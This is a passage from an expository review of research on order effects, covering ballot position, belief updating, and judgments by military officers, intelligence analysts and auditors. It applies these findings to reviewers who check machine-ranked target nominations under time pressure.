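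The result on education is harder to reconcile with the stronger order effects that Krosnick and Alwin, and Holbrook and colleagues, found among less educated people. But Krosnick and Alwin's groups also differed in vocabulary, so their measure partly reflected knowledge. Holbrook's respondents heard the questions by telephone and could not reread them, and schooling may matter more when people have to hold the options in memory. Two web surveys, one by Kraemer and colleagues and one by Keusch and Yan, found no clear effect of education.

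Education is a poor guide to how much someone knows about a particular subject. A nurse who left school at 16 but reads about the Supreme Court in the newspaper every day may have a firm opinion on a case that an engineer with a doctorate has never heard of.

### Three meanings of low information

Researchers use "low information" for at least three situations. A person may know little about the subject in general, know little about the particular case, or be looking at a display that gives little information. The table gives an example of each.

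| What is scarce | In an election | In a targeting cell |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A voter who never follows politics | A reviewer who is new to the region and its armed groups |
| Knowledge of the case | A political scientist who has never heard of the candidates for the water board | An experienced reviewer who has never come across this person |
| Information on display | A ballot with names but no parties | A queue that shows a name, a place and a score |

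Training gives a reviewer general knowledge, but not knowledge of the particular case, such as who was using a certain phone last month. A fuller display can help a reviewer who has never come across the person, if there is time to read it.

Jessee and colleagues treat knowledge as a characteristic of the respondent, which is closest to general knowledge. Elections provide better evidence on the other two, because one ballot can include both a presidential race that most voters have followed for a year and a contest for an office that few of them could describe.

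### Texas judges

Some American states vary the order of candidates' names from place to place or draw it by lot, which works like a split-ballot experiment with real votes. Grant (2017), in *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge*, used 24 statewide contests in the 2014 Texas primaries and runoffs, in which the order was random within each county. Voters in a primary choose a party's candidate for the general election, so party labels can't help them tell the candidates apart.

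Grant found a large order effect everywhere except in a few high-profile races. It was strongest in judicial contests and others far down the ballot, where moving from last place to first raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten points. This pattern is consistent with voters relying on order when they know little about the candidates.

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed these estimates in the blog post *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018). He thought it made sense for the effect to be larger in minor races, but he said he did not know enough to judge whether 10 points was plausible. Grant's analysis was complicated, and Gelman wanted to see plots of the raw data. He also could not work out why Grant had excluded the candidate with the fewest votes from each set of regressions.

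Two other things make the Texas numbers look large beside those from other states. Grant compared first place with last, whereas many researchers compare first place with the average of all the others. If a candidate loses 3 points for every step down a list of four, first place is worth 9 points more than last place but only 6 more than the average of the others. Choice fatigue also strengthens primacy far down the ballot, and Grant's comparison between contests cannot separate its effect from that of weak knowledge.

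### A state where order should not matter

New Hampshire's voters, by contrast, get an unusual amount of news about presidential candidates, because the state holds the first primary of each election season and candidates spend heavily there. In 2006, when the state's supreme court heard a challenge to the state's ballots, the attorney general argued that New Hampshire's voters were among the best informed in the country and called it "implausible" that any of them chose a candidate by ballot position.

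MacInnis and colleagues tested this in primaries from 2000, 2002 and 2004 and general elections from 2012 and 2016, using the rotation of names across the state's 323 voting places. They ran one test per candidate. In the primaries, 90 percent of the 51 tests pointed towards primacy, and the significant effects averaged 2.8 points. In the general elections, 67 percent of the 33 tests did, and the effects that were significant or nearly so averaged 1.1 points. In 2016, Donald Trump gained 1.7 points from being listed first and Hillary Clinton gained 1.5, both close to the threshold for significance.

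These averages overstate the typical effect because they leave out all the effects too small to be significant. The 51 tests are also not all independent. Eleven of the 17 primary races had only two candidates, whose order effects are nearly mirror images, so the 22 tests from those races amount to only about 11 independent comparisons. Two political campaigns, one of them a co-author's, had paid Krosnick and Miller, two of the researchers. The analysis of the primaries began as an expert report in the court case, which ended with an order to rotate names.

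Even so, the results make it unlikely that heavy news coverage removes the effect entirely, though coverage did seem to reduce it. MacInnis and colleagues counted newspaper articles about each race and estimated that primacy was 2.4 points weaker in the most publicized contests than in the least publicized. When they controlled for the type of election, the presence of an incumbent and the margin of victory together, the estimate for publicity was still sizable but no longer statistically significant. With only 84 candidates, they had little chance of separating influences that tend to occur together.

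### First place and the right job title

California draws a random alphabet before each election and uses it to order the names on the ballot. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, analysed more than 23,000 local elections there between 1996 and 2023, with over 85,000 candidates. They theorise that voters ration their attention and use it where it is most useful. If so, the advantage of being listed first should shrink as the office becomes more important and information about the candidates becomes easier to find.

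The bonus averaged 1.5 percentage points. It was near zero in elections for mayor and as high as 4 points in elections for public finance officers and school superintendents, whose work few voters follow. Firoozi and Carney also measured public interest in each office by how often people searched for it on Google. They estimated a bonus of 2.3 points for the office that drew the least interest and −0.2 points for the one that drew the most.

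They then compared candidates. The ballots in these elections do not show parties but do show a short job title, which may be almost everything a voter learns about a candidate.

| Who was in first place | Bonus from being first |
|---|---|
| Any candidate for a county office | 0.9 points |
| Any candidate for a city office | 1.2 |
| Any candidate for a school board or other special district | 2.0 |
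| A candidate who did not hold the office already | 0.9 |
| An incumbent | 2.9 |
| A candidate for city council with no job in city government | 1.0 |
| A candidate for city council with a job in city government | 2.8 |

Incumbents gained about three times as much from being listed first as other candidates. In contests without an incumbent, candidates whose job titles showed relevant experience gained two to four times as much from first place as those without such experience, although the estimate for city officials is imprecise. Candidates with vague titles such as "businessperson" or "retired" gained much less.

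The satisficing rule predicts this pattern. Suppose a voter who stops early finds a certain candidate acceptable with probability p. The candidate gets that voter's vote with probability p when listed first. In a lower position, the candidate gets it only if the voter has also rejected everyone above, so the probability is p times some fraction. The gain from first place is therefore proportional to p. If hurried voters are three times as likely to accept an incumbent as a newcomer, the incumbent gains three times as much from being listed first.

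More information on the ballot does not always weaken primacy. A title that makes one candidate look good enough gives a voter a reason to stop reading, which helps that candidate most at the top of the list. Party labels instead let voters find the candidate they would probably prefer without knowing anything else. Pasek and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, studied 402 candidates in statewide California elections, and Chen, Simonovits and colleagues, in *The impact of candidate name order on election outcomes in North Dakota*, studied general elections in that state. Both found stronger order effects when the ballot did not show parties.

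Incumbency seems to have had the opposite effect in New Hampshire, where primacy was 1.1 points weaker in races with an incumbent. But MacInnis and colleagues compared whole races, while Firoozi and Carney compared candidates. The voters may also have differed in how much they knew about the candidates. People in New Hampshire have usually had years to watch a governor or member of Congress and may have a firm opinion of them. A voter who has never heard of anyone on a water board knows the incumbent only from the label on the display.

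### Voters who came for the president

When local elections fall on the same day as a national one, many people come to vote for president and know nothing about the school board candidates. Primacy effects should therefore be stronger on those days, even though turnout is higher. Chen and colleagues found larger effects in presidential years in North Dakota, and Pasek and colleagues found especially strong effects in obscure California races with high turnout.

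In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) used more than 29,000 local elections to examine which candidates benefit from being listed first. The data come from the same California archive that Firoozi and Carney used, so the two studies are not independent. Being listed first raised a non-white woman's probability of winning a seat by almost nine percentage points, compared with just under 2.5 for a white man. The differences between groups were widest in crowded races and on national election days, when local voters tend to know least. They suggest that being listed first helps most when voters would otherwise have overlooked the candidate.

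Not every study finds that election timing matters. A study of California city councils and school boards by Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant, cited in the MIT Election Lab's overview of ballot order research, found that candidates listed first won office four to five percentage points more often than expected by chance, whether or not the election coincided with a statewide one. These researchers all inferred what voters knew from the election date instead of measuring it, and the date also affects the length of the ballot and so how tired voters are.

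### Two invented candidates

An experimenter can avoid these problems by inventing the candidates and controlling what voters learn about them. Kim, Krosnick and Casasanto (2015), in *Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections*, did this in a national web survey. Participants read about two fictional candidates for the US Congress, Alan Mitchell and Robert Swanson, and voted for one. The researchers varied the order of the names and how much participants read about the candidates' positions.

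Smith and Alonso (2017), in *I-O Outside I-O*, a research column for work psychologists, report a primacy effect of 15.3 points in a sample of 572 people. The effect was 28.3 points among those who had read little about the candidates and 1.7 points among those who had read more. An effect of 28 points would turn a tie into a win of 64 percent to 36 for the candidate listed first.

If half of the participants were in each condition, the standard error of each effect is about 6 points. The difference between the two effects is then a little over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 1.7-point effect is compatible with a true effect of 10 points or more, so the experiment does not establish that a fuller description eliminates primacy.

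The effect was also stronger among people who felt torn between the candidates, which supports the ambivalence explanation. It was stronger among those with less education and among those who said they had put in less effort. Education did not matter in the Supreme Court surveys. It may have mattered here because nobody knew anything about Mitchell or Swanson beforehand, so participants depended on how well they absorbed an unfamiliar description, and schooling may help with that.

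These effects are far larger than those in real elections. Even voters who know the least about a judge have usually seen a yard sign or heard a name from a neighbour, and those who know nothing can skip the contest. Kim and colleagues' participants had no such help. Their experiment is better evidence that the amount of information displayed changes the effect than of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

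### Six parties that meant nothing

In *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, Johnson and Miles gave voters no information about the parties. They made up six, each named with three random consonants, such as the CTN Party and the XBJ Party. Six parties can be listed in 720 orders, so they recruited 720 students at Coventry University and gave each one a ballot paper with a different order. Each party therefore appeared in each position 120 times, with the other five in every possible order. The students had to mark one party, and to guess if they were unsure.

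In this experiment, the parties at the top and bottom of the list got significantly fewer votes than those in second, third and fourth place. If primacy simply grew stronger as information decreased, it should have been strongest here.

Johnson and Miles see this as a limit on the explanation that voters look for reasons to accept each candidate and think of more reasons for the early ones. Voters can only do that if they know something about the options. Nobody can think of a reason to vote for the HTB Party, so voters won't think of more reasons for the first party on such a list than for the last. The less voters know, the more they should rely on position, until they know so little that they have to guess and the advantage of first place disappears.

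The result doesn't fit easily with the other explanation of primacy, in which people stop at the first acceptable option. MacInnis and colleagues suggest that a voter with no information may settle for the first name because nothing seems to be wrong with it. Nothing was wrong with any of the six parties, so a voter following that rule would have chosen the first, but it got less than a sixth of the votes. Perhaps people need a reason to favour an option before they will stop at it.

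However, the students' instructions may have influenced their choices. People who have to guess may try to choose in a way that feels random, and the middle of a list may feel more random than either end. Reading six short names also takes only a few seconds, so stopping early would have saved little effort. Guessing does not always produce the same pattern, though. The MIT Election Lab mentions older research in which students who guessed on multiple-choice exams tended to pick one of the first few answers. Kim and colleagues could not have found a preference for the middle, because their list had only two options.

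The students did not choose entirely at random. The three parties whose names came earliest in the alphabet got 457 votes and the other three got 263, a much larger imbalance than any due to position. Johnson and Miles note that the particular letters, rather than alphabetical order, may have caused this. Either way, when the display gave no substantive information, people responded to an irrelevant feature.

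In a second experiment, Johnson and Miles repeated the procedure with 720 students and the names of six real British parties. Votes differed greatly between parties but not significantly between positions. The students had views about Labour and the Conservatives, and they presumably looked for the party they wanted. But with 720 voters and six positions, the standard error of each position's vote share is about 1.4 percentage points, so the experiment would probably have missed a bonus like the 1.5 points in California's local elections.

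### Reasons for and reasons against

More direct evidence supports the idea that the reasons people think of first have an advantage. Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg (2017), in *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage*, asked why voters prefer candidates who already hold office. In their first experiment, with 256 people, participants tended to think about the incumbent first. In the second, with 427 people, changing which candidate participants thought about first also changed how strongly they preferred the incumbent. The influence came from the order of people's thoughts, so it could favour a familiar name anywhere on the list.

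The same mechanism can also favour the last name. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, a study of Ohio elections, Miller and Krosnick (1998) argue that voters who can think only of reasons against the candidates will think of the most reasons against the first name listed and the fewest against the last. Johnson and Miles object that this theory does not specify when people switch from looking for reasons in favour to reasons against.

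A supervisor in a targeting cell could influence that switch. If reviewers have to explain why they approved a nomination, they will look for reasons to approve, which should favor the early nominations. If they have to write down the strongest reason to doubt each one, the early nominations may get the closest scrutiny instead. Either way, reviewers need information to reason from, and an experienced officer who sees only names and scores may know as little about a stranger as the Coventry students knew about the HTB Party.

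## When the last item wins or order has no effect

Time pressure, fatigue and weak knowledge often strengthen primacy, but sometimes there is no primacy to strengthen. People who hear a list tend to favour its last options, and the Coventry students who voted on six meaningless parties avoided both ends of the ballot. Recency is especially common when people judge evidence presented in sequence, and it has been found among accountants and air defence officers judging cases in their own field. A hurried reviewer will therefore not necessarily favour the evidence they read first.

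### The belief-adjustment model

Most research on evidence order in accounting uses a model that the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992. In this belief-adjustment model, a person holds a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and moves it whenever a piece of evidence arrives. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe this as anchoring on the current position and then adjusting it. The size of the adjustment depends on how strong the evidence is and how much room the belief has to move:

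evidence for: new belief = old belief + β × strength × (1 − old belief)

evidence against: new belief = old belief − α × strength × old belief

Strength, α and β all range from 0 to 1. α is the person's sensitivity to evidence against the claim, and β is their sensitivity to evidence for it. Someone with an α of 0 ignores all contrary evidence.

Suppose a reviewer has a belief of 0.5 that a certain phone belongs to a courier. The file contains one item for the claim and one against it, each with a strength of 0.6. The reviewer is fully sensitive to both, so α and β are 1.

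| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for, then against | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, then for | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The evidence for the claim moves the reviewer's belief 60 percent of the way to certainty, from 0.5 to 0.8. The evidence against it then removes 60 percent of that belief, leaving 0.32. In the other order, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The reviewer ends up thinking the claim is probably false in the first order and probably true in the second, so the later evidence has more influence in both cases.

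The last item can win because strong beliefs have further to fall. A negative item of strength 0.6 lowers a belief of 0.9 by 0.54, but a belief of 0.2 by only 0.12. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. Bad news lowers a belief most when good news has just raised it, and the reverse holds for good news.

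Suppose a reader starts with belief s and sees supporting evidence of strength a and opposing evidence of strength b. With full sensitivity, the belief ends at a + (1 − a)(1 − b)s if the supporting evidence comes last, and at a(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − b)s if it comes first. The difference is the size of the recency effect. It equals a × b, or 0.36 in the example, whatever the starting belief. With lower sensitivity it is α × β × a × b, so halving both sensitivities cuts the effect to a quarter.

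In this model, order should make no difference when all the evidence points the same way. For example, if doubt starts at 0.5 and two items of strength 0.6 and 0.3 support the claim, doubt falls to 0.2 and then 0.14 when the stronger item comes first, and to 0.35 and then 0.14 when the weaker one does.

Under Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating beliefs, order would not matter for mixed evidence either. An item that moves a belief from 0.5 down to 0.2 has to be four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. An item that moves a belief from 0.5 up to 0.8 has to be four times as likely if the claim is true, so the two cancel in either order and the belief returns to 0.5. The same contrary item would lower a belief of 0.99 only to 0.96, whereas someone following the belief-adjustment model with full sensitivity would drop to 0.40. People who are sure of something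 rarely change their minds that much, so their sensitivity to contrary evidence must often be well below 1.

Laboratory tests support the main predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the items conflicted, and stronger recency when their values were further apart, as the formula implies. The recency persisted even after training to help participants understand the task.

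### How falling attention turns recency into primacy

The example assumes that the reviewer gives both items equal attention, but a tired or hurried reviewer may give the second less. The table uses the same two items and reduces only the reviewer's sensitivity to whichever comes second.

| Sensitivity to the second item | Belief if evidence for comes first | Belief if evidence for comes last | Order effect |
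|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 | Recency, 36 points |
| 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.44 | Primacy, 12 points |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Primacy, 60 points |

An attentive reader shows recency, and a reader who never gets to the second item shows strong primacy. Between these extremes, order has no effect when the reader gives the second item only five eighths of the attention it deserves, so the absence of an order effect does not prove careful reading.

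Whether pressure increases primacy therefore depends on how it affects attention. If pressure reduces attention equally throughout the file, the recency effect shrinks but does not reverse. Primacy appears only if attention drops from one item to the next, as when a reader tires or runs out of time.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected this kind of decline in long series of evidence, where people respond less and less to new items. For short series, their predictions depend on when people give their judgment and how hard the evidence is to take in. The table gives their predictions for mixed evidence.

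| Evidence | A judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short but complex or unfamiliar | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

People who have to state their belief after every item update it step by step, as in the example. People who give one judgment at the end can weigh everything together if the evidence is short and simple. They start from the first item and adjust once for the rest, usually too little, so they favour the beginning. When the evidence is harder, it becomes too demanding to hold in mind all at once. Pietsch and Messier (2017) explain in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* that people then fall back on updating item by item, even though nobody has asked them for a running judgment, and recency returns.

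In surveys, difficulty makes people favour the first options on a visible list, but in this model it makes them favour the last item in a short series of evidence. Predicting whether difficulty will increase primacy therefore requires knowing whether the person is choosing from a list or weighing evidence.

The way a file reaches a reviewer could matter as much as its contents. If a reviewer follows a suspect for a month and revises a confidence score step by step with each report, the latest report is likely to weigh heavily. A reviewer who reads the finished file once and gives a single judgment at the end could favor either the early or the late reports, depending on how familiar the material is.

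### Patriot officers

Operators of the Patriot, an American missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, have to decide whether an aircraft on their screens is hostile and whether to engage it. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot officers on the simulators at Fort Bliss in Texas. Under certain conditions, the order in which the officers received the same information changed how they identified an aircraft and which engagement actions they took.

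Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* reports, in the summary of a talk on the research, that the officers showed primacy when they could explain the latest information away and recency when they could not. This held for two-person teams as well as for individuals.

For example, an aircraft might give the correct electronic reply for a friendly flight and then leave the corridor set aside for friendly flights. An officer could suppose that the pilot is avoiding a storm and go on believing that the aircraft is friendly. If the aircraft bombed an allied base instead, the officer would have no such explanation, and the last fact might decide what the officer believes.

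The belief-adjustment model cannot account for stories of this kind because it gives an item the same strength wherever it appears, whereas the Patriot officers reinterpreted an item in light of what they already knew. This seriously limits the model's use for intelligence files, where much of the evidence is ambiguous. A report that a phone changed hands a month ago is strong evidence against the claim that its user is a courier, unless the reviewer decides that the courier gave the phone to his brother and still borrows it.

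Time pressure could strengthen or weaken primacy here, because explaining away a contradiction takes thought, and so does working out what it means for the earlier evidence. Entin, Serfaty and Forester (1989), in *Sequential processing of information from multiple sources*, also found that evidence order had a critical effect in a computer task loosely based on a missile warning officer's work. Results like these suggest that order effects aren't limited to students answering questionnaires, but they don't support a general rule that the first item wins.

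### Army intelligence analysts

The military study closest to a targeting cell's work, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner's *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (1989), suggests a primacy effect. Pairs of Army intelligence analysts received a realistic battlefield scenario, judged which of three routes the enemy would most likely take, and stated how confident they were. They then received three rounds of intelligence reports and gave a new estimate after each.

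In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), every round contained 15 reports. Three supported each of the two most likely routes, and the other nine were neutral. This balance gave the analysts little reason to become more confident, yet their confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route a pair had chosen at the start. The analysts usually recognised that a contrary report was contrary, but they gave it less weight than a supporting one. They often rated such reports as neutral, and sometimes treated them as deliberate deception by the enemy.

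The belief-adjustment model can reproduce this pattern if sensitivity to contrary evidence is low. If the reviewer in the example is fully sensitive to supporting evidence but only a quarter as sensitive to contrary evidence, their belief ends at 0.68 when the supporting evidence comes first and 0.77 when it comes last. Both figures are well above the starting point of 0.5, although the two items cancel out. Order now makes much less difference, and most of the error comes from giving too little weight to the contrary evidence.

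Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people judge after each item in a short series, but a drift towards primacy in a long one. The analysts judged after every round, but 45 reports are a long series, so the result challenges the model less than it may seem.

This is also not quite a primacy effect of the kind an experiment on order would measure, because all the analysts received the same reports and differed in the route they had favoured beforehand. The study shows that an early judgment resists later evidence but, unlike the Patriot experiment, it did not test whether the same reports in another order would have led to a different conclusion.

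Martin Tolcott described the follow-up work in a paper for Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992). A brief orientation on biases in judgment reduced the analysts' bias towards their first estimate, as did displays that showed the uncertainty about the enemy's positions. Analysts also paid more attention to contrary evidence when they could choose which items to get information about than when they were given it. If that holds in other settings, a reviewer who has to ask for the next piece of evidence may be better protected against primacy effects than one who scrolls through a finished summary.

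### Sixty clues about an explosion

Cheikes and colleagues tried to replicate the finding with 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. The participants had to explain the 1989 explosion that killed sailors on the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has established its cause. The possible causes were overenthusiastic ramming of the powder bags, a spark from friction, and sabotage by the gun captain.

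The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round divided 100 points among three explanations (ramming, sabotage and friction). The first two rounds favoured ramming and sabotage and contained no contrary evidence. By the end, friction had the best ratio of supporting to contrary evidence.

Half of the participants also used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence trainers recommend to guard against sticking with a first idea. They filled in a grid with the evidence in rows and the explanations in columns, rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted each explanation, and learned to concentrate on the contradictions.

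Ramming had the highest average score after the first round and after the last, with or without the grid. Participants without the grid gave friction an average of 30 points after the first round and 29 after the last. Cheikes and colleagues call this a primacy effect but regard the evidence for it as weak. The participants disagreed with the researchers about the value of some of the evidence, and their scores varied a lot. The case for friction was also narrow. Subtracting the researchers' ratings of the contrary evidence from those of the supporting evidence gives 9.0 for friction, 7.75 for sabotage and 7.25 for ramming, so a participant could reasonably have preferred any of them.

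Cheikes and colleagues compared how strongly people believed in an explanation with how they rated the next round of evidence about it. Across the whole group, the correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People misread evidence as pointing the opposite way in only 14 of 984 ratings, but they rated it as stronger or weaker to suit what they already believed.

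The correlation was about half as large among the experienced analysts, 0.23 against 0.47. The breakdown by method is odder.

| Participants | Without the grid | With the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Experience as an analyst | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| No such experience | 0.77 | 0.19 |

The grid greatly reduced bias among people without experience. It did not reduce bias among the professionals, whose slight increase could be due to chance. But each group had only five or seven people, and Cheikes and colleagues treated the nine observations from each person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

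Something other than bias could explain the correlation. Someone who knows a lot about static electricity may find friction plausible from the start and, for the same reason, take later evidence of friction more seriously. Everyone also received the rounds in the same order, so results can't be compared between orders. The experiment is better evidence that people's current beliefs correlate with how much weight they give new evidence than that the first items determine those beliefs.

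The participants were not in a hurry either. They worked by email and took up to two hours, or at most two minutes per piece of evidence, whereas the reviewer in a targeting cell has eighteen seconds for an entire file.

Tolcott wrote that little was known about how stress affects thinking in combat. The question had become urgent for the US Navy after the USS Stark did not defend itself against an attack in the Persian Gulf and suffered serious casualties, and the USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner there. The Navy responded with a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which set out to combine very short decision times, high workload and ambiguous information in one simulation. The reviewer faces all three conditions, but the study of the Iowa explosion involved only ambiguous information.

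More recent work on intelligence analysts has concentrated on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues studied 161 people to examine whether the layout of the grid reduces that bias and whether intelligence analysts are as prone to it as their reputation suggests. Confirmation bias can produce primacy, because people hold on to what they believed first, but a study has to vary the order of the evidence to test for this.

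### Auditors

Auditors collect evidence bit by bit to check whether a company's accounts are reliable, so accounting researchers took up Hogarth and Einhorn's model early. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) is one of the first examples. Recency has remained the usual finding in auditing, financial accounting and tax, according to Pietsch and Messier's review, although Anderson and Maletta reported primacy among auditors in 1999.

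In 1993, Kennedy compared auditors with business students. Both groups judged whether a company was likely to stay in business, and gave a single judgment after reading all the evidence. The students, who were unfamiliar with the task, showed recency. The auditors did not. This agrees with the prediction that people fall back on updating item by item when the evidence is hard for them. (Hogarth and Einhorn's model would strictly have expected the auditors to show primacy, so it gets only part of the credit.)

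Weak knowledge therefore strengthened recency, whereas among voters who knew little about the candidates it strengthened primacy. A reviewer who is new to a region might be influenced more than an experienced colleague by whatever comes last in a file.

Experience does not always reduce recency. Arnold and colleagues found in 2000 that it did not when auditors had a large amount of information to handle. A 2005 review by Kahle and colleagues concluded that experience and knowledge generally failed to reduce recency in accounting, and some of the studies found that they increased it. Kennedy's auditors may have avoided recency because they had a short series of evidence on a familiar question, which is much easier to handle than a large number of documents.

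A lack of order effects can be a bad sign, because people who aren't relying on the evidence are little affected by its order. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, asked tax advisers about ambiguous tax treatments and varied both the order of the information and what the client wanted. The order affected the experienced advisers but the client's wishes did not, and the reverse was true of the inexperienced advisers. Perhaps the experienced advisers were following the evidence, while the inexperienced ones were leaning towards the answer the client hoped for.

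### Justification and deadlines in auditing

Kennedy also found that having to justify a judgment reduced recency. In Tetlock's murder trial experiment, people who knew they would have to justify their verdict showed no primacy. Accountability seems to work against whichever order effect people show when they make little effort. Kahle and colleagues similarly concluded that recency in short series depends more on effort than on experience. A supervisor can therefore ask reviewers for reasons without first finding out whether they favour the start or the end of a file.

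The effect of deadlines is harder to judge. Auditors work under constant time pressure, and accounting researchers had long known that this pressure and the order of information each affect them. But Pietsch and Messier reported in 2017 that nobody in the field had studied how the two interact. They proposed that moderate pressure would make auditors try harder and so reduce recency. Heavier pressure would overload them, so they would update their judgment after each item and recency would return. Under extreme pressure, they might ignore some of the information or even decide at random.

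These are hypotheses, and the second conflicts with Kruglanski's experiments, in which time pressure strengthened primacy. Both could be right about different readers. A reviewer who rushes through every line, revising their judgment as they go, will remember the last contradiction best, while one who skims after the opening paragraph will give it too little weight. To tell which kind of reading a deadline produces, an experiment would need to record how far people read as well as what they decided.

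Studies of other audit tasks suggest that auditors under time pressure choose what to skip by its apparent importance as well as its position. Glover (1997) found that time pressure made auditors less likely to let irrelevant information dilute their judgments, because they concentrated on what mattered. In Braun (2000), auditors under pressure kept counting errors in the accounts but paid less attention to signs that the errors might be fraud. Coram and colleagues (2004) found that hurried auditors left some sample items untested, but only when the risk of a serious misstatement was low.

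Warning people about time pressure seems to help. When Low and Tan told auditors during audit planning that time would be short, the auditors performed better because they spent more time on the most effective tests. A reviewer with the same warning might go straight to the facts that could rule a nomination out, wherever they appear in the file. Without such a plan, the reviewer may first skip whatever looks routine, such as a line about a change in a phone's registered owner.

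## When the order comes from a machine ranking

In the survey and ballot experiments, the order carried no information about merit. A Texas judge listed first was no better qualified as a result, so any votes gained from that position were mistakes. But a machine ranking is meant to put the strongest candidates first, so someone who approves more of the candidates at the top may be using it as its designers intended.

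### How much favouring the top is justified

Bias, for a ranked queue, is the part of the top's advantage that the accuracy of the ranking does not justify:

bias = gap in approval rates − gap in validity rates

A nomination is valid if the person or object really is what the file claims. Suppose the first nomination in the queue is valid 90 percent of the time and the tenth 60 percent of the time. Reviewers who could always recognise a valid nomination would approve at those same rates, a gap of 30 points. If the actual reviewers approve 95 percent and 45 percent, the gap is 50 points. The extra 20 points are bias, with 5 from approving too many nominations in first place and 15 from rejecting too many in tenth.

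If the order is random, as on a randomized ballot, the validity gap is zero and the whole approval gap is bias. Bias can also be negative. If the validity gap is 30 points, reviewers who approve 80 percent of files in first place and 70 percent in tenth are making too little use of the ranking. Zero bias doesn't mean good judgment, since reviewers could match the validity gap by approving a random 90 percent of first-place files and a random 60 percent of tenth-place files.

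### Why the nominations have to move

The subtraction can show that reviewers favour top-ranked nominations too much, but not that position is the reason. The software may wrongly put a nomination first because its file is full of calls and sightings, and reviewers may independently overrate it for the same reason, wherever it is in the queue.

To find out, researchers have to randomly move nominations between first and tenth place, as in a split-ballot experiment, using old cases where they know the truth and nobody will act on the result.

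A preference for the top of a machine-ranked list has two possible sources. Some reviewers stop at the first acceptable option or tire as they go, which would favour the top of any list. Others believe the software has put the strongest cases first and treat first place as evidence, much as voters seem to treat the word "incumbent" on a ballot. Researchers can separate the two by randomising the order and telling a random half of the reviewers that it is arbitrary. If first place adds 20 points among reviewers who believe in the ranking and 8 among those who know the order is random, about 8 points come from position alone and 12 from trust in the machine.

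Whether 12 points is too much depends on how accurate the ranking is and on whether it adds information that isn't already in the file. If the score comes from the same intercepted calls the reviewer is reading, a reviewer who takes it as separate confirmation counts the calls twice.

### Best first or worst first

Two studies moved items up and down a page, though neither involved a military task. *Information Search Within a Web Page* (Lu and Hutchinson, 2025) modelled how shoppers look around an online store before their first click. In one experiment, 132 female students ranked 60 products from the clothing retailer Forever 21. At least five days later, they had five minutes to shop on a version of its website, with a chance of winning something from their cart. The opening page showed 40 of the products in ten rows of four. Some students saw their favourites first, some saw them last,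 and the rest saw an arbitrary order.

The table gives results from a 2017 draft of the paper. A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.

| Order of products | Fixations before the first click | Areas of the page looked at | Furthest place reached, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 78.6 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| Random | 94.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Worst first | 109.4 | 27.7 | 29.7 |

Shoppers who saw the worst products first made 39 percent more fixations than those who saw the best first. If the three groups were of equal size, that difference is about two and a half standard errors. The group that saw a random order fell in between, only about one standard error from each of the others.

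Stopping early is sensible when the best products come first, because those further down are worse. When the worst products came first, shoppers only partly made up for the bad order. On average they reached the thirtieth product, and a shopper who stopped there would have missed her ten favourites.

Lu and Hutchinson also found that their model fitted better if the threshold for clicking changed during the search, and in the draft it fell over time. A shopper with a good ranking therefore sees her favourites while her standards are still high, whereas a bad ranking shows her mediocre products first, and she is more willing to settle by the time the good ones appear.

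Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, did something similar with web searches, placing the result people needed at different positions on the first page. When it was low on the page, people searched longer and were less likely to find it, especially if they were looking for information rather than a particular website. Here too, the extra effort did not fully compensate for the bad ranking.

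Both studies show how a ranking directs attention. Neither compared people under a tight deadline with people who had plenty of time.

### Why a deadline can justify more reliance

A hurried reviewer learns less from the file, so they should give the ranking more weight. The table shows how three reviewers would behave if they made the best use of both the ranking and the file, and approved a nomination only when at least 80 percent sure it was valid. The first nomination is again valid 90 percent of the time and the tenth 60 percent.

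| How often the reviewer reads a file correctly | Approves in first place | Approves in tenth place | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 80% of the time | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
| 60% of the time | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

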